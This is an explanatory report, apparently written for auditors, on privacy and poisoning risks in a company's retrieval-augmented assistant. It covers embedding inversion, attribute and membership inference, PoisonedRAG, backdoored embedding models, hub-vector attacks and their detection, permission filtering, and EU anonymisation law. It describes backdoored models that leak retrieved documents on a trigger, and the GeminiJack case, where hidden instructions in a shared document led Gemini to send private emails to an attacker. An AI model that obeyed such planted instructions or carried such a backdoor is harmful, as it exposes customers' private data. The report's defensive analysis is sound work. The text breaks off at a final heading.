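Both Vec2Text studies tested GTR-base. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of their Wikipedia passages from its embeddings, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9.0% of theirs. The later attack used at most five rounds of correction instead of 50 and kept only one guess per round. Its networks were also trained on web search passages instead of Wikipedia, with many fewer passes through the data. An auditor who runs a quick attack on the company's embeddings and reports 9% may therefore greatly understate what a patient attacker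 could recover.

Longer texts are also harder to recover. Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens from embeddings made by ada-002, an older OpenAI model, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) extended their texts from an average of 20 words to 80, and one of their word-overlap scores fell by over 43%. They suggest protecting short texts by lengthening them before embedding. This may hide the exact wording, but their test doesn't show that it hides a name or an illness.

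Many companies embed passages of several hundred tokens. Morris and colleagues tested passages of at most 128 tokens, so their results give little guidance on how much of a long complaint an attacker would recover from its embedding.

An attack can look much more or less successful depending on how recovery is scored. In the test with 81 tokens, exact recovery was 8.0%, but the word-overlap score was 84 out of 100. Elaasar and Lopes also used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context. It was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose, including the Wikipedia passages, only 9.0% of which the attack on GTR-base recovered exactly.

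Cosine similarity can fall even when the recovered text shares more words with the original. When Zhang and colleagues applied ZSinvert's correction step to GTR embeddings, word overlap rose from 32 to 54, but the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the recovered and original texts fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

AI judges can overstate how much an attack recovers. GPT-4 found leaks in over 80% of the emails that ZSinvert reconstructed, but it was asked whether the reconstruction revealed *any* information about the original, so a correct topic could be enough for a yes. Reports that cite such a figure should include the question the judge was asked.

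### A wrong reconstruction with the right diagnosis

In an illustration separate from their measured results, Elaasar and Lopes give the original text as "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" and the reconstruction from text-embedding-3-small as "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how is it treated?"

This reconstruction counts as a failure under the exact-match rule. It contains only seven of the original's twelve words and adds a question about treatment, but it includes the disease's full name.

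Someone who asks about diabetes doesn't necessarily have it, but a customer might mention having diabetes in a support ticket that asks for an urgent repair. If the attack changed the ticket's wording as much as it changed the question's, the thief would still learn the diagnosis. The thief might not need to recover a name, because a customer number stored beside the embedding would identify the person to anyone who also had the customer list.

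### Names

Name recovery should be measured separately, because an attack can recover names even when it gets other parts of the text wrong. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which earlier researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. It recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Some of the other names were slightly wrong, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson". A thief with a customer list could often work out the right surname from an error that small.

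ALGEN recovered names less accurately than text in general. Chen and colleagues checked how many organisations, places, dates and similar items survived in its reconstructions, and the overall scores were 20 to 24 out of 100. The score for word order on OpenAI's embeddings was about 41. The boiler company therefore can't use a general reconstruction score to estimate how many surnames its embeddings would reveal. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure the recovery of names.

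### Inferring an attribute without the text

An attacker who wants to know one thing about a person, such as an occupation or an illness, can skip the reconstruction. In attribute inference from embeddings, the attacker embeds a list of possible answers and picks the one closest to the stolen embedding. For example, suppose that a stolen ticket has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and that the attacker embeds two candidate statements:

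- "The customer is ill" has the embedding (2, 2, 1), so its similarity to the ticket is 8/9, or 0.89.
- "The customer is moving house" has (1, −2, 2), so its similarity is 4/9, or 0.44.

The attacker concludes that the customer is ill. This method needs no training, but it always produces an answer, even when no candidate is true. Attackers and auditors who test for this leak should therefore include harmless candidates and ignore weak matches.

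Zhu and colleagues tried this on several kinds of text. When they compared the candidates directly with the original embeddings, they identified the nationality and occupation of people in Wikipedia biographies about 95% of the time. They also reconstructed the text first and compared the candidates with the reconstruction, which was 94% accurate for both attributes. This second method works even if the victim's model rejects single-word inputs. These facts are easy to identify because biographies usually give them in the first sentence.

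Numbers were harder to recover. Accuracy on blood pressure readings in emergency-room notes was 43% with the original embeddings and at most 25% with reconstructed text. Phone numbers and meter readings may be similarly difficult, although Zhu and colleagues chose not to test phone numbers or addresses.

Attribute inference can also work on embeddings from an unknown model. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of medical records with vec2vec and compared them with 2,673 disease descriptions. They counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions applied to the patient. When the two embedding models came from different families, the success rate was 9% to 36%, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. With closely related models it reached 90%, but the untranslated embeddings did at least as well in those cases. A list of ten diseases with one correct entry is poor evidence about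 any single patient, but it could help someone choose which of 200,000 records to examine more closely.

### Confirming that a text is in the database

In membership inference from embeddings, the attacker guesses the text of a ticket, embeds it with the company's model, and looks for the same list of numbers in the stolen database. Morris and colleagues treat a similarity of exactly 1 as proof that the guess is the original text. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers had found different texts with similar embeddings, but the team saw no sign that this was a problem in the Vec2Text experiments.

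A similarity of 0.99 is much weaker evidence. In the example of the glass artist, a sentence with the wrong birthday and birthplace scored 0.99. If the company's database rounds the numbers to save space, even the correct text may score slightly below 1, and the attacker may be unable to tell "the 14th" from "the 15th".

Someone who can only chat with the assistant can't see the embeddings, so they would have to judge from its answers whether it had retrieved a particular ticket. Raelijohn and colleagues list membership inference in a vector database among the attacks that become possible once the attacker knows the embedding model, but they don't test it.

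Standard phrases are the easiest targets for a thief with a copy of the database. Suppose a web form at the boiler company produces sentences such as "Customer 4821 cannot pay the March bill." Four-digit customer numbers and twelve months allow only 120,000 such sentences. Embedding them all, at about ten tokens each, would have cost 12 cents at the 2023 price. The thief could compare the results with the stolen embeddings and list every customer who had missed a payment, without reconstructing any text.

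## Poisoned embedding models and vector databases

Someone who steals a copy of the vector database can only read it, but an attacker who can influence what the search returns can also change the assistant's answers. The attacker can do this by changing one of three things.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Questions affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The embedding model | Control of the model that the company downloads | Those that contain a trigger |
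| A document | A way to add text, such as filing a ticket | The few that the attacker wrote the document for |
| A stored vector | Write access to the database, or to a dataset of ready-made embeddings | Potentially most of them |

### Backdoored embedding models

A backdoored embedding model gives ordinary text normal embeddings but maps text containing a trigger to a region the attacker chose. If a customer's question contains the trigger, the search returns whatever tickets lie in that region. A document that contains the trigger can turn up among unrelated tickets.

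Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, put backdoors into two open embedding models and left the document collection unchanged. An AI agent then answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, searching several times if needed. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On ordinary questions, the backdoor changed the score by less than 2 points. Adding the trigger lowered it by 19 to 31 points, because the search returned irrelevant passages. Other versions kept returning one chosen document or made the agent search for longer, which costs the owner money.

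The boiler company should therefore pin its embedding model by recording the exact version and hash and refusing to load anything else. This protects only against later swaps. The company can't hash a hosted model, but it can save the embeddings of a hundred fixed sentences and recompute them regularly. If the new embeddings clearly differ from the saved ones, the provider has changed something.

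The company should also run fixed test queries after every update to the model, the index or the tickets. It could take 300 real customer questions, save the ten tickets that the search returns for each, and compare these lists with the results after each update. New tickets will change some lists, but a ticket that enters many lists at once or a list that changes completely is a warning sign.

Like tests of the assistant itself, these queries miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. One trigger that Xu and colleagues used was an ordinary English word, but another was a pair of symbols that few customers would type.

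### Documents written for one question

A poisoned document has to be similar enough to the target question for the search to return it, and convincing enough for the language model to repeat its claim. In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five texts per target question to a collection of 2.68 million clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Across all the paper's tests, the rate was about 90%. The attacker could neither read the collection nor query the language model. The size of the collection offered little protection because a poisoned text competes only with the few texts closest to the same question.

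Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack in October on 100 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. With five poisoned passages per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 of the HotpotQA responses and 92 of the Natural Questions responses. With one passage, it appeared in 60 and 64, respectively. Some HotpotQA responses contained it even without poison, so the single passage accounts for 46 of the 60. A Llama model with 70 billion weights was hardly more resistant than the 8-billion-weight model used in the main tests.

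Counting every response that contains the attacker's answer overstates the harm, because a response may mention the answer to reject it. An AI judge found that the smaller model endorsed the false answer in 35 of the 100 HotpotQA responses with one poisoned passage, and was unsure about nine others. Endorsements rose to 61 when Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, so the company shouldn't rely on a warning in the prompt.

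They also tested detectors that look for unusual gaps in the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. The best detectors caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer when there was one poisoned passage, but none of 96 when there were five. The search returned only five passages, so the poisoned ones could fill the whole list and leave no normal passages for comparison. An auditor should ask how many poisoned passages a vendor used in its tests.

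Many systems add a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved document and reorders the results. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a reranker trained only on harmless data cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 72.6% to 34.8%. (Their starting figure may be lower than Dahal and Xiong's because they checked only the first sentence of each answer.) When they designed the poisoned documents to get past the reranker, the success rate was 72.2% with five documents and 58.6% with one. This required the reranker's weights, which are often public; without them, the rate with five documents was 63.0%. A reranker is therefore worth having, but mainly as a defence against attackers who haven't planned for it.

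These experiments used fairly small or old language models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested a more recent one, GPT-5.5, with outdated documents instead of planted ones. Without documents, the model answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in each of three fields, but the outdated documents misled it in 74 of 83 medical cases, 12 of 46 legal cases and two of 18 coding cases. A model's ability to answer correctly without documents therefore does not reliably protect it from misleading ones.

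### The black-hole attack

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack that doesn't depend on what users ask. It relies on *hubs*, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others.

In a space with many dimensions, a point near the centre of the data is a natural hub. Suppose embeddings were random points with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a point to the centre would average 1,000, and the squared distance between two points would average 2,000, because both lie away from the centre. With so many coordinates, the random differences largely cancel out, so nearly all pairs would have a squared distance between 1,800 and 2,200. A vector at the centre would then be closer to almost every point than any other point is.

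With only 10 coordinates, the averages would be 10 and 20, but the distances would vary much more. About a tenth of the other points would be closer than 10, so the centre would have no advantage.

Real embeddings leave the area around their centre almost empty, so a vector planted there has little competition in search results. They also cluster by topic, and each cluster has a nearly empty centre. When Li and colleagues added 1% more vectors at the overall centre, these took about 30% of the places in the top ten results. Spreading the added vectors over the centres of many clusters usually worked much better.

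The main tests ran on FAISS, a widely used search library, with one exact and three approximate index types. Three open models (Contriever, BGE and GTE) produced the embeddings. The table gives the range across these models for exact search.

| Dataset | Top-ten places taken by planted vectors | Questions with a planted vector in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
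| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The approximate indexes gave similar results. The paper's headline figure of 94.4% is the highest of nine combinations, and the lowest is about half that. In a complete question-answering system, the attack lowered the F1 score on HotpotQA from 51.8 to 37.0.

In the boiler company's database, 1% would be 2,000 vectors, though Li and colleagues call the number of planted vectors small. A customer couldn't plant them by filing tickets, because the company's own embedding model computes the vector for each ticket. The attacker must either have write access to the database or publish a dataset of ready-made embeddings that the company then downloads.

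The company can avoid the second route by downloading only text and embedding it itself. Re-embedding the whole database also replaces every planted vector with one that matches its text. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often, but the cost depends on the size of the database. Re-embedding 200,000 tickets of 300 tokens each would cost about $6 at OpenAI's 2023 price. The false text would remain, but only questions close to its meaning would retrieve it.

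### Counting how often each vector appears

Because a hub has to appear in many results, an auditor can find one by counting. Suppose the company runs 40 varied customer questions and looks at the top three results for each. That gives 120 places, which 24 different records fill as follows:

| Appearances | Number of records |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 18 | 1 |
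| 38 | 1 |

The auditor ignores records that never appear, since most records in a large database don't and the median would be zero. Here the median is 3. The typical distance from it, known as the median absolute deviation, is 1. A standard score based on these is

score = (appearances − median) / (1.48 × median absolute deviation)

The record with 38 appearances scores 35/1.48, or about 24, and the one with 18 scores about 10. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) treats scores above 5 as potential threats. A score based on the mean (5) and standard deviation (7.6) would miss both records. The top record's 38 appearances inflate both figures, so it would score only 4.3.

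The record with 18 appearances might be the staff's standard advice on restarting a boiler, which is useful to everyone without heating. The count could also flag other legitimate documents, such as the page with opening hours and phone numbers, templates with the same closing text, and short, vague tickets like "Please call me back". The auditor should check which questions returned each flagged record. The count of 18 makes sense if those questions were all about heating, but the record with 38 appearances needs further checking if its questions included leaks, bills and forgotten passwords. The auditor can then re-embed that record's text and compare the result with the stored vector. A clear mismatch means that the vector didn't come from that text.

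Habler and colleagues built their scanner at Cisco around such counts. In two collections of about 5,000 images with ten planted hubs each, the scanner ranked nine of the hubs in its top ten and all ten in its top 20. They also scanned a million clean web passages to see what it would flag without an attack. The highest scores stayed below 10, while planted hubs in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. The collections were so different that this comparison is only rough, so the company should record its own database's scores while it has reason to trust the database.

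A planted vector can also target one subject. In another of their tests, 15 harmless hubs pushed all ten targeted ones out of the top ten scores. The scanner found all ten once the researchers used only questions on the targeted subject. The company should therefore count separately for leaks, bills and other common subjects. These counts will probably still miss a poisoned document written for a single question, because that document may appear in only one list.

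The choice of test queries also matters. Li and colleagues used a sample of stored documents as queries and removed every vector with more than twice the median count. On HotpotQA, this cut the planted vectors' share of the top ten results from 77% to 7%. The search still found about 95% of the right results, and the missing 5% roughly indicates the harm to legitimate documents.

The same defence failed against attackers who had positioned their vectors using public collections of questions instead of the stored documents. The share fell only from 93% to 92%, because the planted vectors were close to users' questions but far from the documents used as test queries. Real customer messages would be better test queries. The attack based on public questions was weak on four of 14 datasets, where the questions resembled the documents. It might also be weak at the boiler company, where the documents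 are largely earlier customers' questions.

### When poisoning exposes private information

Poisoning exposes private information only if the search can reach a sensitive record and the person who receives it lacks permission to see it. A ticket with a false phone number, or a planted vector that only pushes the right tickets out of the results, corrupts an answer but reveals nothing private.

Suppose the head teacher's neighbour is also a customer. If the neighbour can search only their own tickets, a backdoored embedding model can return the wrong ticket, but never one of the head teacher's. If the search covers every customer's tickets, a backdoor that always returns one chosen document could show the head teacher's ticket about the operation to anyone who types the trigger.

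A shared database can leak data even if no one has poisoned it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested one used by several tenants (separate customers or departments). Without permission checks, 98–100% of their test searches returned another tenant's data, because the search ranks records by relevance regardless of who is asking.

The language model that writes the answers can also leak records. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that reveals the retrieved documents when a question contains a trigger, while the search works normally. The model can reveal only the documents it receives from the search, so a permission check before the documents reach it limits the damage.

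Such a check is not enough if the data can reach someone other than the person asking. Habler and colleagues cite GeminiJack, a demonstration by the firm Noma Security in which one shared document with hidden instructions made Google's Gemini search send months of private emails and files to an attacker. The employee who searched could have had permission to read them, but the attacker didn't. A company therefore also has to restrict where its assistant can send data.

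### Checking permissions before the model sees a record

A secure search returns a record only if it is relevant and the user is allowed to see it. Software can check permission during the search or afterwards. If it finds the ten closest tickets and then removes seven that belong to other people, the user gets only three, and may miss other relevant tickets of their own that ranked eleventh or lower. Filtering during the search avoids this.

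*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers filtering after retrieval insufficient by itself, because the database has already returned the forbidden records and one faulty filter would pass them to the model. It recommends separate storage areas for the most sensitive records.

The database can also enforce the rule through row-level security. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested this on 50,000 documents in *Beyond Similarity Search*. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, row-level security cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so the design is a better reason for confidence than the test result. All these filters depend on correct ownership labels. An attacker who can edit the labels can open a private ticket to everyone, so the company should set each ticket's labels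 when it stores the ticket and log every change to them.

The filter protects only searches that go through it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, warns that weak authentication or wrong permission settings can expose the stored text and embeddings directly.

For the boiler company, strict permissions conflict with the database's purpose, which is to let the assistant use other customers' repairs. One solution is to keep two collections. The first would hold general repair advice written by staff, and every customer could search it. The second would hold the tickets, and each customer could search only their own. To test this after every update, an auditor can put a canary in one invented customer's ticket and ask for it while logged in as another. The auditor should check the records that reach the model as well as its reply, since the model may receive the canary without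 repeating it.

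## When text no longer counts as personal data, and how cleaned text is checked

Permission checks limit who can see a ticket. The boiler company went further and cleaned its tickets so that they would no longer be personal data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of such cleaning as legal rather than technical. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. If the cleaned tickets are anonymous, the company can keep them indefinitely and share them. If they aren't, it has been using its customers' data in the mistaken belief that the GDPR didn't apply.

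### The draft European test

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the most detailed account of when data stops being personal. The Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted this first version on July 7 to update a 2014 opinion. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until October 30. In late November, the EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* page listed the consultation as closed and showed no final version, so the details may still change.

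Text counts as personal data if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person. If either condition is not met, the data is anonymous. A support ticket nearly always meets the first condition.

Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in some context, with or without a name, so that they can be treated differently. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

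The chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice, though not zero, given the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time, available technology and what other information exists. The EDPB advises against arguing that nobody would want to identify these people, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. Its list of those who might do it includes neighbours, colleagues, journalists, rogue employees and criminals, which would probably cover many people on the head teacher's island.

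The anonymisation also has to work for everyone in the dataset. If 199,999 tickets are anonymous and the head teacher's isn't, the company has to treat the whole archive as personal data unless it handles that ticket separately.

### Three criteria, and why a failure doesn't settle the matter

To make the test usable, the EDPB sets out three criteria.

*No record isolation* means that the data contains no unique combination of values relating to one individual. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) gives the counterexample of a staff dataset without names in which only one person is a part-time director in the legal department within a certain salary band. A "record" here is everything in the data known to relate to the same person. So if the boiler company replaces each name with a fixed code, a customer's twelve tickets form a single record,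 which is much more likely to be unique than one ticket alone.

*No linkage* means that nobody can connect a record to one about the same person in a different dataset. Van Bael & Bellis describe a retailer that deletes names but keeps postcodes, product categories and purchase dates, while a partner's loyalty scheme holds the same details next to names.

*No inference* means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depends on this data, not on general knowledge. For example, location tracks from a phone app may contain no names, but if a track shows the phone in one building every night and in another every working day, it reveals where the owner lives and works.

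Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis, because a failure is a warning sign and doesn't prove that someone can be identified. For example, a ticket that reads "Fault code 119, reset it three times, upstairs radiators cold, pressure 0.4" may well be the only one in the archive with that combination, so it fails on isolation. But a stranger reading it wouldn't know who wrote it. Further analysis is needed to determine whether anyone could single out the writer using the ticket and whatever they can link to it.

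Linkage works the same way. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone could match a medical table to another dataset by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Several people share those values, so the match alone identifies nobody. The match does identify someone if the other dataset adds a name, or a detail that only one of those people has. Otherwise the combined data has to be tested against the three criteria again.

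An organisation can carry out this analysis in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences in people's access and abilities and assumes that someone can use any identification method that exists, so the organisation may protect data that is already anonymous. The contextual approach considers what each likely holder could actually do, which follows the law more closely but fails if the organisation overlooks one of them. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if the first finds a problem. This is sensible for the boiler company because most of its tickets are about radiators.

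### Results with and without one person's records

The inference criterion is awkward because any useful dataset allows conclusions about people. A bank's anonymised loan records may show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. If the bank uses this pattern to assess a new applicant, it draws a conclusion about someone who was never in the dataset.

The guidelines use a comparison to separate the two kinds of conclusion. Let D be the original dataset and A the anonymisation process, so A(D) is the anonymised result. Let S be some property of a person called John Smith. Let D′ be D with everything about John Smith removed, and A(D′) the result of running the same process on it. If an attacker can infer S equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference can't have come from John Smith's data, because A(D′) was made without it. If the attacker can infer S only from A(D),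 the inference relies on John Smith's data, and the criterion isn't met.

With K for whatever else the attacker knows, the comparison is between

Pr(S | A(D), K) and Pr(S | A(D′), K)

For the boiler company, D is the raw archive and A is the cleaning program. After reading the cleaned tickets, someone who knows the island might be 95% sure that the head teacher had an operation in March. If the head teacher's tickets were left out of the archive before cleaning, the same reader might be only 2% sure, so the inference depends on the head teacher's data. On an estate where many tickets mention unpaid bills, a reader might put the chance that a particular customer is in debt at 31% with that customer's tickets in the archive and 30% without them. The conclusion may be unfair to the customer, but it comes from the neighbours' tickets.

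The comparison resembles the one in differential privacy, but D′ leaves out all data about the person instead of a single record. It also checks only one inference about one person, so a good result for the head teacher is not evidence about the next customer.

An auditor can't repeat this check for every customer, so it is better to choose those most at risk, such as people who have rare jobs, live in small places or have long ticket histories. If A includes training the assistant, the auditor should also train several models on each version, because training runs differ by chance.

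The company needs the raw tickets to make A(D′). Once it has deleted them, it must instead argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge. The guidelines allow this argument, but it is harder to demonstrate. Deleting the tickets promptly is good for customers, and the EDPB counts it in an organisation's favour elsewhere in the analysis, so the company should run the comparison first and then delete them.

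### EDPS v SRB, and who holds the data

The same cleaned ticket can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* explains that Deloitte never received the database that matched codes to people. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them.

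The EU's Court of Justice decided the case on September 4, 2025. According to the press release, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) settled three points:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without any need to examine its content, purpose or effect.
- Data with codes in place of names is not personal data for everyone in every case. If the recipient really can't identify the people, it may be anonymous for that recipient.
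- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it, at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could or couldn't work out.

The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The Court applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB uses the same reasoning for the GDPR.

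For the boiler company, the first point means that a cleaned complaint about a rude engineer still relates to the customer who wrote it. The other two mean that the company still has its duties to customers even if it cleans tickets before sharing them. The table applies the draft guidelines to four possible holders of the cleaned tickets.

| Holder | Whose ability to identify people counts | Likely result |
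| --- | --- | --- |
| The company, which keeps the originals | Its own | Personal data |
| A firm that hosts the database on the company's instructions | The company's | Personal data |
| A university that uses the tickets for its own research | The university's | Depends on what the tickets still contain |
| A university that is likely to pass them to someone who can identify customers | Also that of the later recipient | Personal data |

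The second row matters most in practice. Sending only the embeddings to an outside host still falls under it, because the host has to treat the embeddings as personal data if the company would. Contracts change little here. A clause that forbids the university to identify anyone can support technical protection, but the EDPB doesn't treat it like a legal ban.

Cleaning also has to cover people other than the author. On May 5, 2026, Talus (2026), the EDPB chair, sent the European Commission comments on search data that a law requires Google's parent company to share with rival search engines. Under that law, anonymisation concerns only the person who typed the search, and the GDPR still protects anyone whose details appear in it. The comments address only that law, and the EDPB warns against applying them elsewhere. But a cleaning program can easily make the same distinction, by hiding the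 details of the landlord who wrote a ticket and leaving in the tenant's.

The definition of personal data may still change. Stephenson Harwood reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU reforms, included a proposal to write parts of the SRB judgment into the GDPR, and that the EDPB opposed this. White reported on October 22, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. They still have to negotiate the final text.

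### Trained models and embeddings

The assistant trained on the tickets needs its own assessment. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), requested by the Irish regulator, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because the data can remain "absorbed" in the model's weights and come out again. Under the opinion, authorities should decide case by case. They should accept a claim of anonymity only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their data from the model itself is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or not.

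A model built to answer questions about particular people in its training data can't be anonymous. The boiler company's assistant has a different purpose, so whether it counts as anonymous depends on the kind of evidence an authority would want to see, such as extraction tests, membership inference and exposure scores. The EDPB allows for different levels of testing, since an internal model that only employees can use faces fewer attackers than one anybody can download. If the company builds on someone else's base model, it should also check whether that model's developer processed personal data unlawfully, and check more thoroughly where the risks are greater.

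The same reasoning may cover embeddings. According to the opinion, information can relate to a person even when it exists only in a machine-readable code that hides the connection, and an embedding fits that description well. But no court or data protection authority appears to have issued a binding decision that names text embeddings.

The closest thing is BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, in which Bavaria's data protection commissioner tells public bodies that vectors computed from personal data generally remain personal data. The commissioner's reason is that a similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying text, which is how the attribute inference described earlier works. This guidance doesn't bind private companies. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025),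 joint guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, notes a practical advantage of vector databases, which is that a company can update or delete their contents more easily than it can change what is in a model's weights.

The boiler company should therefore assume that its embeddings are personal data if the tickets were personal data when it embedded them. Cleaning the text before embedding it helps, but the company can only find out how much by testing the vectors.

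### The UK, the United States and Japan

British law kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after Brexit, and the UK regulator also looks at who holds the data. In its best-known test, the *motivated intruder* test, a company checks whether a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge, but who wants to identify someone, could do so by searching the internet, reading public records and asking around. The intruder is assumed to have no special hacking skills and not to commit burglary. This test is easier to run than the EDPB's, which includes criminals and intelligence agencies among the possible attackers, but a company that passes it hasn't considered what would happen after a data breach.

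US health-data rules, known as HIPAA, are closer to a checklist. A hospital's data no longer counts as identifiable if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't actually know that what remains could identify someone, or if an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. The 18 include names, phone numbers, most places smaller than a state and all parts of a date except the year. The rules cover health providers, insurers and their contractors, so they wouldn't apply to a boiler company, but many cleaning tools follow the list. A tool that did would remove the island and the 14th from the head teacher's ticket but keep "head teacher", because occupation isn't on the list.

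Japanese law relies more than EU law on duties that continue after the text is cleaned. A business that produces "anonymously processed information" must follow the regulator's standards and publish what kinds of information it contains, and neither that business nor a recipient may try to re-identify anyone. In the EU, an organisation must first show that identification is unlikely, and a promise not to attempt it is only supporting evidence.

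### How programs find identifiers

Cleaning programs use three main techniques.

Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed shape, such as a zero followed by ten digits, or letters around an @ sign. Some numbers also have a built-in check. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can test whether a 16-digit number could be a card number. This test rules out about 90% of boiler serial numbers that happen to be the same length. Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but it misses most names and any phone number spelled out in words.

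Entity recognition uses a neural network trained on text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. The network labels each word using the words around it, so it can recognise "Rose" as a name in "Rose rang about the boiler" but not in "the pressure rose". It does worse on text unlike its training data. Many of these networks were trained on newspaper articles, and they will miss more in customer messages that are typed in lower case, misspell street names or are partly in Welsh.

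A language model can find identifying details by their meaning. If it is told to mark anything that could help identify the writer, it may flag "the only school on the island", which has no fixed format and isn't a name. But it can also reword the ticket while cleaning it, give different results on different days, and follow an instruction that a malicious customer writes in a ticket, such as "leave this message unchanged". It's safer to have the model return only a list of passages and let ordinary software replace them. If an outside provider runs the model, the company is also sending that provider its raw tickets.

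It can make sense to flag a ticket as poisoned only when two filters agree. But the company should remove anything that even one detector marks as an identifier, because missing a surname is worse than losing a word. This will also remove some useful text, such as a part number that looks like a phone number. Checking against a list of the manufacturers' own codes would save most of these part numbers. The detectors also won't check a document's properties unless they are set up to do so, and the BayLfD warns that Word and PDF files regularly carry an author's name there.

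### Recall by type of identifier

Detection rates measured on hospital notes or court judgments don't transfer reliably to messages about boilers. The company has to measure its own, by having people mark every identifier in a sample of raw tickets and counting how many the program finds. Suppose that 1,000 tickets give these results:

| Type | In the sample | Found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
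| Email addresses | 400 | 398 | 99.5% |
| Phone numbers | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Names | 1,800 | 1,728 | 96% |
| Street addresses | 600 | 546 | 91% |
| Illnesses and family circumstances | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 3,520 | 3,357 | 95% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% recall for this program, even though it misses most of the illnesses. The 30% is very rough because it is based on only 20 examples, and the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

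High recall per identifier can also mean a fairly high failure rate per ticket. If each ticket holds four identifiers and the program finds each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, it cleans a ticket completely with a probability of

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

About 15,500 of the 200,000 tickets, or almost 8%, would keep at least one identifier. An auditor should ask for recall for each type of identifier and for the share of tickets with no identifiers left.

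### A job, a town and a date

A ticket can come out entirely clean by that measure and still point to one person. Imagine this one, after the program has done its work:

> Hello, [NAME] at [ADDRESS]. I'm a pharmacist in Kelmouth and I go into hospital on 14 March, so please send someone the week after.

The program has removed the name and the address and found nothing else on its list. But suppose Kelmouth has 9,000 adults, six of them pharmacists, and one of the town's pharmacies has posted a public notice that a named colleague will be away from March 14 and a locum will cover. A reader could use the job to narrow the 9,000 adults to six, then use the date to identify the person from the notice.

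The ticket fails all three of the EDPB's criteria. It is probably unique in the archive, the notice links it to a name, and the two together reveal a hospital stay that isn't in the notice. Unlike the ticket about fault code 119, it also fails the further analysis, because the notice is public and a neighbour could find it in minutes.

The company could replace the details with vaguer ones, so that the ticket reads "I work in health care and I'm away in mid-March". The assistant would learn just as much about scheduling a repair from this version. Deleting only the town would help less than it seems if the archive also stores the engineer's depot or the visit time next to each ticket.

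### What language models add

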